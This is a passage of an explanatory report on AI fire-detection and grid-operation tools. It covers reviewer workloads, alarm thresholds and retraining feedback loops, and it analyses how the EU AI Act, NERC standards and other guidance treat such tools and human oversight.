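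A service whose analysts check the alerts suits a small fire department that has nobody to watch a screen at night. In a trial that EPRI describes, the analysts filtered out alerts caused by industrial smoke, geyser plumes and dust before the electricity company's staff saw them. The service costs around $50,000 a year per camera, including the analysts' work.

The fire department never sees the alerts that the company's analysts reject. It can count the false alarms that reach it, but if an analyst dismisses a real fire as dust, the department only learns of the fire from someone else and may never find out that there was an alert. A contract could require the company to hand over its rejected alerts each month so that the department can compare them with its fire records.

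Satellite detections often reach fire agencies through weather forecasters. Some US National Weather Service offices text emergency managers when forecasters identify a hot spot, see a fire intensify rapidly or expect a dangerous wind shift. Forecasters can also tell them where the wind will push the fire in the next few hours, which a camera analyst usually can't. But a heat reading from a pixel several kilometres wide doesn't show whether somebody lit the fire on purpose, so the agency still has to check on the ground or by camera.

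The practice developed informally. The *FENC Satellite Data Task Team Final Report* (2023) from NWCG, which coordinates wildfire agencies across the United States, quotes a Weather Service executive as saying that innovation in the field was outpacing policy and guidance. In June 2024, NOAA held a week-long evaluation of its Next Generation Fire System and a tool forecasters use to send hot-spot notifications. Participants, including forecasters and state wildfire managers, worked through simulated fires, according to Meteorological Technology International's *NOAA tests next generation wildfire detection and warning tools*.

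Pano AI's analysts screen detections before the fire service sees them. The satellite system instead posts its detections on a dashboard that forecasters, dispatchers and first responders can all see at once, PreventionWeb reports. A busy forecaster therefore can't delay an alert, but dispatchers may see it before anyone has checked it. Given the false-alarm rates of satellite products, a dispatcher who acts directly on the dashboard has to judge whether a detection is a real fire.

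### A reviewer's day when the wind rises

A reviewer can easily check five alerts a day, but alerts don't arrive evenly. In a hypothetical example, one reviewer covers a large region and receives an average of six alerts an hour, at random times. Each check takes 3 minutes, and 10% of the alerts are real. The reviewer is busy for an average of 18 minutes an hour, or 30% of the time.

In queueing theory, the average wait before a check begins is ρs / (2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy and s is the length of a check. At six alerts an hour and three minutes per check, the reviewer is busy 30% of the time and the average wait is 0.6 minutes. On a dry, windy day, the volume triples to 18 alerts an hour, with the same share of them real fires. The reviewer is then busy 90% of the time, and the average wait rises to 13.5 minutes, about 21 times as long.

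| Invented case | Alerts per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait | Real fires flagged per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 6 | 30% | 0.6 minutes | 0.6 |
| Windy day | 18 | 90% | 13.5 minutes | 1.8 |
| Windy day, stricter threshold | 9.7 | 49% | 1.4 minutes | 1.6 |
| Windy day, second reviewer | 18 | 45% each | under 1 minute | 1.8 |

When more than 20 alerts arrive an hour, the reviewer can't keep up, and the queue grows until the wind drops. Fires also spread fastest on windy days, so delays do the most harm then. A hurried reviewer may also make more mistakes, either approving whatever the software proposes (automation bias) or dismissing a real smoke plume after seeing many dust clouds.

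In the third case in the table, the software has a higher confidence threshold for sending an alert. For illustration, I assume this removes half of the false alerts and a tenth of the real ones.

With a stricter alert threshold, people check the alerts for 16 of the 18 real fires in a ten-hour day about 12 minutes sooner, but the software never flags the other two, so somebody has to call them in. The stricter threshold reduces the total delay if those calls arrive within about two hours of when the alerts would have come. Calls may take longer in remote country, and one fire that burns unnoticed for half a day can do more damage than 16 short delays.

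Some of the missed fires would only be detected late, because the camera captures the area again every two minutes and a growing plume becomes easier to recognise. If the agency can call in a second reviewer before the wind rises, it avoids the trade-off altogether.

### Choosing the threshold from data

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, measured this trade-off on two public detectors and 4,306 test images. At the same certainty threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. The same certainty score can therefore mean different things in different detectors, so an agency can't reuse one detector's threshold for another.

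Sandireddy sets the threshold from labelled examples instead. If the detector scores 999 images of real fires and the target is to miss at most 5% of fires, the threshold is the 50th lowest score. A new fire image of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of scores, so it has at most a 50 in 1,000 chance, or 5%, of scoring below the threshold.

| Target for missed images | Fire-free images that raise an alarm |
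|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5–1.5% |
| 5% | 1.2–3.0% |
| 1% | 6.7–21.9% |

The last step is difficult because the detector finds nothing in some fire images and scores them zero, so no threshold can recover them. The target is an average over all fire images, and the miss rate can be higher for some types. With a 5% target, both detectors still missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, which is often the first visible sign of a wildfire.

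None of these settings would work unchanged on a large camera network. At 8 million images a day, an alarm rate of 1.2% would produce 96,000 daily alerts, while ALERTCalifornia's software reportedly sent about 100. The two systems aren't directly comparable, because the test images include many deliberate lookalikes and a camera network can compare successive frames and different views. Still, reducing alerts to 100 a day takes very heavy filtering, and neither CAL FIRE nor the university appears to have published how many visible fires are filtered out.

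### Fires that no reviewer sees

A reviewer can reject a false alarm but can't act on a fire that the software never flagged. In 2024, the cameras picked up 1,668 of the 7,553 fires in CAL FIRE's area, so the agency learned of the remaining 78% by other means.

Many of those fires were probably out of sight. In *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending*, Puech, de Moor and colleagues (2026) calculated the distance from the nearest camera site to where each of 817 California fires started in 2024. Half (49.8%) were within 10 km and 92.8% within 32 km. These percentages are upper limits on the share of fires the cameras could see, because the calculation ignores mountains, and a canyon can hide a fire from a nearby camera. Without knowing how many of the missed fires were in view, nobody can work out the software's own miss rate.

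Emergency calls cover most of the gap. They work especially well in populated areas, and in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 residents reported flames almost as soon as they appeared. Staffed lookout towers now contribute little. Rogers reports that 217 of California's more than 600 towers remain, and about 50 are regularly staffed, mostly by volunteers. Aircraft find some fires after thunderstorms, and CAL FIRE's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion* reports that one of the agency's planes detected several lightning fires in 2026. Weather satellites cover the whole state but miss most small fires, which FireSat is meant to find.

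These sources tend to miss fires in the same places. When a small fire starts in a remote canyon at night, nobody is nearby to report it, no lookout is on duty, and it may be too small for a weather satellite to detect. Puech and colleagues propose using patrolling drones to find such fires. In their simulation, a $100 million network finds 97.3% of past fires. However, the simulation counts a fire as found whenever a drone comes close enough, so it tests the drones' reach but not how well their detectors work.

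### What the software learns from its reviewers

Reviewers' decisions also become training data. Gulf News' *California turns to AI to help spot wildfires* describes how a CAL FIRE intelligence specialist went through recorded detections in 2023 and told the system whether each was a fire. This is an effective way to remove common false alarms, and EPRI reports that the false-positive rate fell during the Pano AI trial as the models learned.

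Retraining the software on reviewers' labels can pass on their mistakes. If a reviewer labels a thin plume of smoke as dust, the retrained software is less likely to flag the next thin plume. If the software doesn't flag it, no reviewer will see it and correct the error. Wrong labels will tend to fall on faint early smoke, which is the hardest to label and the most valuable to detect.

Even if reviewers label every alert correctly, their labels cover only what the software flagged. Suppose the software flags 80 of a season's 100 fires, along with 720 false alarms, so that 10% of its alerts are real. After retraining, it flags 70 of the 100 fires and 360 false alarms. The share of real alerts rises to 16% and reviewers have about half as many alerts to check, but the software now misses 30 fires instead of 20, and the reviewers' records don't include the missed fires.

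The same gap would undermine Sandireddy's method. If an agency sets a 5% target for missed fires using only fires the software already flagged, and the software misses 20% of all fires, the true miss rate is 20% plus 5% of the remaining 80%, or 24%.

An agency can add fires it learned of from calls, aircraft or satellites to the software's training data. Staff can go back through the stored camera images from before the first report, find the earliest frame with visible smoke and label it. This gives the software examples it lacks and lets the agency measure how often the software misses fires in the cameras' view. A second person could relabel a sample of the rejected alerts to measure how often reviewers are wrong.

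### Whether fires stay smaller

There is fairly good evidence that AI alerts lead to earlier reports, but the evidence that they lead to smaller fires is weak and comes mostly from single cases like the one near Auburn. A meteorologist at Arizona Public Service, the electricity company that uses Pano AI's cameras, says that alerts arrive on average about 45 minutes before the first 911 call. She doesn't say whether this average includes fires that callers reported first, and a few very early alerts could account for much of it.

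Anguelov (2025), in *AI for climate change adaptation*, looked for an effect of more advanced detection tools in CAL FIRE data, focusing on 2013 to 2023. Detection became faster as the agency adopted these tools, but the area burnt increased and crews did not contain fires any sooner. Anguelov attributes this to climate change. The study provides little evidence for or against the present system, because the software reached all the command centres only in September 2023, near the end of the data.

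More recent comparisons are hard to interpret because CAL FIRE also expanded its workforce, budget and drone fleet between 2019 and 2026, and the camera network grew. A fall in average fire size could come from any of these changes or from a wet year. In strong winds, early detection may make little difference, because crews can't stop the fire even if they arrive quickly.

CAL FIRE aims to keep 95% of fires to 10 acres or less, but better detection can raise that percentage without preventing any large fires. For example, if 94 of 100 known fires stay small, the agency misses its goal. If cameras also find 20 tiny fires that would have gone out unnoticed, the total becomes 114 of 120, or 95%, and the agency meets its goal.

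A fairer test would compare fires that started in view of a camera with fires that started out of view, both before and after the software arrived. It would match fires from the same weeks with similar weather and distance to the nearest fire station. Crews, budgets and drought affect both groups, so a change only among the fires in view would be better evidence that the software made a difference. To separate the software's effect from that of the cameras, the test would have to use sites that had cameras before 2023. CAL FIRE has the dispatch records for this, and the university knows where and when it installed each camera.

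## What laws and grid reliability bodies require

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on what developers must show before a grid company or fire service uses their AI. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems and places few requirements on most other software. Most of the tools described so far are probably not high-risk, so the strict requirements would not apply to them.

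### When an electricity tool is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI that developers intend as a "safety component" in the management and operation of certain infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. Recital 55, an explanatory passage, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. One of its examples is a water pressure monitor, since water keeps flowing without one but dangerous pressure goes unnoticed. Oddly, this means the high-risk category may cover software that protects a grid but not software that runs it.

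In May 2026 the European Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. Under the draft, a safety component must itself perform a protective function, such as detecting a dangerous situation or limiting damage. Tools that only inform, organise or optimise don't qualify. The user must also be a company that a member state has designated as critical under a separate EU directive. Assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

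The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls this a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. It is close to what the electricity industry wanted. Eurelectric (2025), the industry's European association, had asked the Commission to exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms".

The draft's examples are hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them so that an operator can check them. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page on the Act, repeats both examples without explaining the difference.

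A more worrying example is the Commission's exclusion of AI that warns a control room of an impending outage. One reason it gives is that a wrong warning does not itself cause an outage. This covers false alarms but not failures to warn, and in Ohio in 2003 the alarm program did its damage by failing to alert operators. The Commission's better argument is that the warning is only one of several precautions, but an operator who has come to depend on the warnings may not be using the others.

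The Commission writes that human involvement has no effect on whether a use is on the list, so a company can't avoid the rules just by requiring a person to approve each output. Yet the Commission excludes the outage warning partly because the AI does not act by itself and only adds to the operator's options. These positions are compatible if the first is about who decides and the second is about what the tool does, but that distinction is hard to draw.

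### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that, EU legislators postponed them with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. There are now two dates, set out in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026:

- Annex III systems, which include those for electricity supply and emergency services, must comply from 2 December 2027.
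- AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law must comply from 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude systems used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* places the change in a new Article 6(1a), which applies from August 2028. Article 6(1) deals with products, so the most natural reading is that the change doesn't directly affect electricity tools under Annex III, though a court could still take the new wording as a guide.

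Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules apply generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities, such as fire services, must eventually comply even if they are never changed. Retraining a model on new data might not count as a design change, although it can affect the failure rate as much as a redesign.

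### What Articles 9, 14 and 15 require

Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance to suit the system's purpose.

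Setting the threshold before testing is good practice because it stops a developer from choosing it after seeing the results. But the Act doesn't specify a number. One provider might tolerate a failure in 1 of 100 cases and another only 1 in 10,000. Supporting the stricter threshold takes about 100 times as many trials, yet both providers could claim to comply. An authority that objected to the looser threshold would have to argue that it was unsuitable for a grid.

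Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to faults and errors, which the provider can achieve with measures such as backups and fail-safe plans. If the system continues to learn in use, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which the system's outputs distort the data it later learns from. Fire-camera software retrained only on its own alerts has this kind of problem, but the article may not cover it if retraining happens only between releases.

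Article 15 does not require a worst-case bound, so the provider of the hypothetical grid model that fails in half of all storm hours could truthfully declare an accuracy of 99.5%. However, the Act requires instructions to mention known circumstances that affect accuracy, so a provider that had tested storms separately would have to report the result. Without such a test, the provider would have less to disclose, although Article 9 should have made it consider storms.

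Article 14 concerns human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers several of the conditions drawn from the two blackouts. However, neither article requires anyone to measure whether the overseers catch errors. The word "effectively" arguably implies such a test, but a provider could also try to satisfy the wording with a warning about automation bias and a stop button.

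Providers of electricity tools assess their own compliance, without an outside certifier. If a high-risk system contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report the disruption within two days of learning of it. Over time, these reports could provide the failure data that is missing today.

Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail, and a system that meets an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, they had published one such standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI. It covers a company's procedures, so it may improve how the company documents its tests, but it is unlikely to settle how many storm hours a grid model must handle.

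### The law applied to three systems

The classifications below are interpretations. They rely on a draft, no court has ruled on them, and they can change depending on how a provider describes the system's purpose.

A neural network that imitates optimal power flow (OPF) may not count as AI under the Act. The Commission's separate guidelines of February 2025 on the definition of an AI system exclude some programs that only speed up established optimisation methods, and an OPF network comes close to that description. Even if it does count, the draft excludes optimisation tools, and the network's purpose is to find the cheapest output for each plant.

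There is a good argument, however, that a network sending orders straight to power plants would be a safety component if nothing else kept the lines within their limits. The Commission treats AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as a safety component, even though it also improves traffic flow, and such a network would do something similar. The case for calling the network high-risk would be weaker if a conventional run-time check tested each order first, because under the draft, assessors are to consider backups. The check is not AI, so the whole arrangement could fall outside the Act. That may be reasonable, because the check contributes most to safety, but the quality of the check would then depend on other rules.

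An AI system that decides which power lines to switch off so that they don't start wildfires is a harder case. Recital 55 includes systems that protect people and property, but the draft describes protecting them by protecting the infrastructure itself. Switching off a line protects the forest from the infrastructure, so such a system fits the recital better than the draft.

TenneT's GridOptions, a day-ahead advice tool, contains no learned component, so it may not count as AI either. A similar tool with a learned component would resemble the high-risk example of supporting decisions about grid stability, because it would propose ways to prevent overloads. It would also resemble the excluded examples, because it would leave the decision to an operator and protect nothing until someone acted on it. It is somewhat more likely to be treated as excluded, in which case Article 14 would not apply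 even though the operator is the tool's main safeguard.

The draft also gives the example of AI that predicts imbalances every 15 minutes under human supervision, similar to the forecasting part of Swissgrid's autopilot. The Commission accepts that this AI's errors could affect grid stability but excludes it because the link to harm is indirect. The example doesn't cover a tool that also orders the energy, and Switzerland is outside the EU.

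For a satellite fire detector, the relevant entry is point 5(d) of Annex III, which covers AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets priorities for dispatching them. A detector that analyzes satellite images does not evaluate emergency calls. Under the draft, a system that alerts people to an emergency is included only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send responders. General tools that give early indications of disasters are not included.

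A service that sends a list of hot pixels, as FireSat plans to, is therefore probably not high-risk. The draft's wildfire example, by contrast, is a system that predicts how a fire will spread and either triggers the dispatch of crews or clearly recommends how to allocate them. That system is high-risk even though staff make the final decision. A detector that grades its alerts by urgency falls between the two. If a fire service sends crews in that order, the grades set priorities in practice, however the vendor describes them.

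The provider's stated purpose usually determines whether the entry applies, but a fire service that connects an ordinary detector directly to its dispatch system changes that purpose and can take on the provider's legal duties under the Act. The entry fits missed fires less well. A filter that discards every hot spot next to a steelworks effectively rules out sending a crew there, but a provider would probably describe it as part of detection.

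| System | Most likely position | What could make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| OPF network | Outside | It controls plants directly and nothing else enforces the limits |
| Day-ahead advice tool | Probably outside | It learns from data and its main purpose is to protect the grid |
| Satellite fire detector | Outside | It triggers, recommends or ranks the dispatch of crews |

### Binding standards and advice in North America

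The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, they are legally binding in the United States, with penalties that can exceed $1 million a day. NERC also publishes nonbinding advice.

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is advisory. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC surveyed and interviewed people across the industry and found AI already in use in real-time operations. NERC therefore considers it unhelpful to debate whether companies should use AI there, and suggests questions to ask before they do. The paper covers only narrow tools, which work only within the domain they were trained on. For example, a model trained to predict solar output can't be relied on to predict wind output.

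NERC's main warning in its white paper is that new technologies have often failed at first because their designers paid too little attention to how people would work with them. An AI tool can free an operator's attention for monitoring the grid, but the benefit disappears if the company fills the time with other tasks and distractions. The white paper sets no error limit or minimum number of tests.

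The binding standards do not mention AI, but some of them apply to any software in a control room:

- PER-003 requires companies to staff real-time operating positions with operators who hold a NERC certificate. Operators earn it by passing an exam and keep it through continuing training.
- PER-005 requires companies to train operators for their reliability-related tasks and to verify that they can perform them.
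- TOP-001 requires transmission operators to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen after the loss of a component.
- TOP-010 requires a monitor that warns operators if the program that processes their alarms fails.

TOP-010 addresses almost exactly what went wrong in Ohio. A rule like this can improve safety without mentioning a technology, because it names a failure and requires a way to detect it. But it wouldn't necessarily cover an AI advisory tool that keeps running after it stops recognising overloads, because the alarm program would still work. A NERC certificate also doesn't show that an operator can recognise bad advice from a learned model. Under PER-005, companies could train operators to do this by treating the supervision of an AI tool as one of the tasks to verify.

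NERC and FERC do not appear to have issued a binding standard on AI in control rooms since the white paper. Much of their more recent work on AI concerns the large amounts of electricity data centres use. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post from a company that sells compliance training, points out that NERC's cybersecurity standards were not written for models that learn or change often. HSI has a commercial interest in the issue, but it raises a fair question about who approves each new version of a model.

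Grid operators have filled part of the gap with their own policies. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, explains its view of the technology in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). It lists two current uses, forecasting and spotting unusual market prices. In real-time operation, it expects machine learning to support operators with recommendations. It is more cautious about large language models, which it says are poorly adapted to physical principles and lack safety guardrails.

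### Cybersecurity agencies and a nuclear regulator

Operational technology is the computing equipment that controls physical processes, such as opening a circuit breaker. On 3 December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025) describes the guidance as voluntary, with four principles, the first of which is to understand the risks that AI brings to such equipment.

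CISA names two risks that matter for grids even without an attacker. A model may drift, meaning it gradually stops matching the process it describes, and AI may bypass an established safety process. Both are good reasons to keep a run-time check separate from the model it checks.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has examined the question of evidence in more depth. It commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to write *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). The report isn't a rule, but it concerns a sector in which operators must give a reasoned safety case before they run a plant. By contrast, the AI Act's electricity entry excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production, according to the Commission's draft.

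Adelard considers testing alone inadequate for AI because learned systems have incomplete specifications, and because how they reach their answers is hidden, which makes hazards hard to analyse. It therefore recommends analysing the whole system, including its people, monitors and backups, before the AI component.

Adelard is stricter still about models that continue to learn in use. Their safety case would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases. It mostly limits its analysis to models whose training ends before they go into service. A grid company could adopt the same rule at little cost by freezing each version and retesting before an update.

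### How much evidence is enough

| Text | Legal force | Evidence it asks for | Numerical error limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Binding for high-risk systems, from December 2027 for Annex III | Tests against thresholds set beforehand, declared accuracy, design for oversight | None |
| NERC standards | Binding now | Certified and trained operators, regular grid assessments, alarm monitoring | None |
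| NERC white paper | Advice | Answers to questions about the tool and its users | None |
| CISA guidance | Advice | Governance and management of AI risks | None |
| Adelard report | Advice to a regulator | An argument about the whole system | None |

Some errors do far more harm than others, so a single error limit for every AI tool would make little sense. A regulator could instead set limits for particular jobs, or at least require companies to derive a limit from the harm an error would cause and publish it. The AI Act comes closest to this. It sets no numerical limit, but its greater weakness is that most grid and fire tools may never have to meet its requirement.

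The National Academies find that government guidance on AI has made real progress but can't meet the stringent needs of safety-critical systems. They want manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before it comes into broad use, instead of relying on investigations after accidents. They also note that medical AI often relies on a doctor to remain responsible for the patient, whereas in many safety-critical fields a system should meet its requirements without human intervention.

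### Does a duty of human oversight make anything safer?

Ben Green makes a related criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee such algorithms and found two problems. Research suggests that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies call for. Because the policies appear to provide a safeguard, they also make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms and allow vendors and agencies to avoid responsibility. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who should have caught it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

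The second problem is that a company may choose a less accurate tool because an operator will check its advice, which can make the system less safe than it would be without oversight. Suppose a company could buy a tool that gives harmful advice in 1% of cases, but buys a cheaper one that does so in 3% because an operator will check every recommendation. If the operator catches half the errors, harmful advice gets through in 1.5% of cases, which is worse than using the better tool with no check. The company still complies with a rule that requires a human check, and its records show that an operator approved each error that got through.

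Green's evidence comes from government decisions about people, for example in courts and welfare offices, where there is often no clear way to tell whether a decision was right. A grid operator, however, can run a power-flow calculation to check whether a line would overload. Certified operators also know their field better than many officials know the algorithms they use. So the first problem may be smaller in a control room, although the experiments on automation bias don't show that it is.

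NERC's white paper argues for keeping people at the centre. It rejects the view of "humans as hazards" and says operators should be able to question an AI tool's answers. People can notice problems that no designer anticipated, as the callers to FirstEnergy did. Legally, somebody must also have the authority to cut off a city's supply to save the rest of the grid, and must answer for it afterwards. A regulator can question an operator, withdraw a certificate or fine a company, but it can't do any of this to a model.

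These arguments justify keeping a responsible person, but they don't show that the person will catch a model's errors. Accountability is useful mainly when it falls on whoever can reduce the risk. On a grid, that is often the company that chose the tool, set the operator's workload and decided how much a refusal may cost. NERC's standards and Article 26 of the AI Act both place duties on companies, so they are less open to Green's criticism than a rule that only requires human approval.

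Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that the planned human oversight works before they rely on it. He does not propose removing people. A grid regulator could adopt this approach by requiring any company that counts its operators as a safeguard to report how many planted errors they caught, under what workload and in how much time. If the company could not show that its operators caught a useful share of the errors, it would have to show that the tool and its automatic checks were safe without them.
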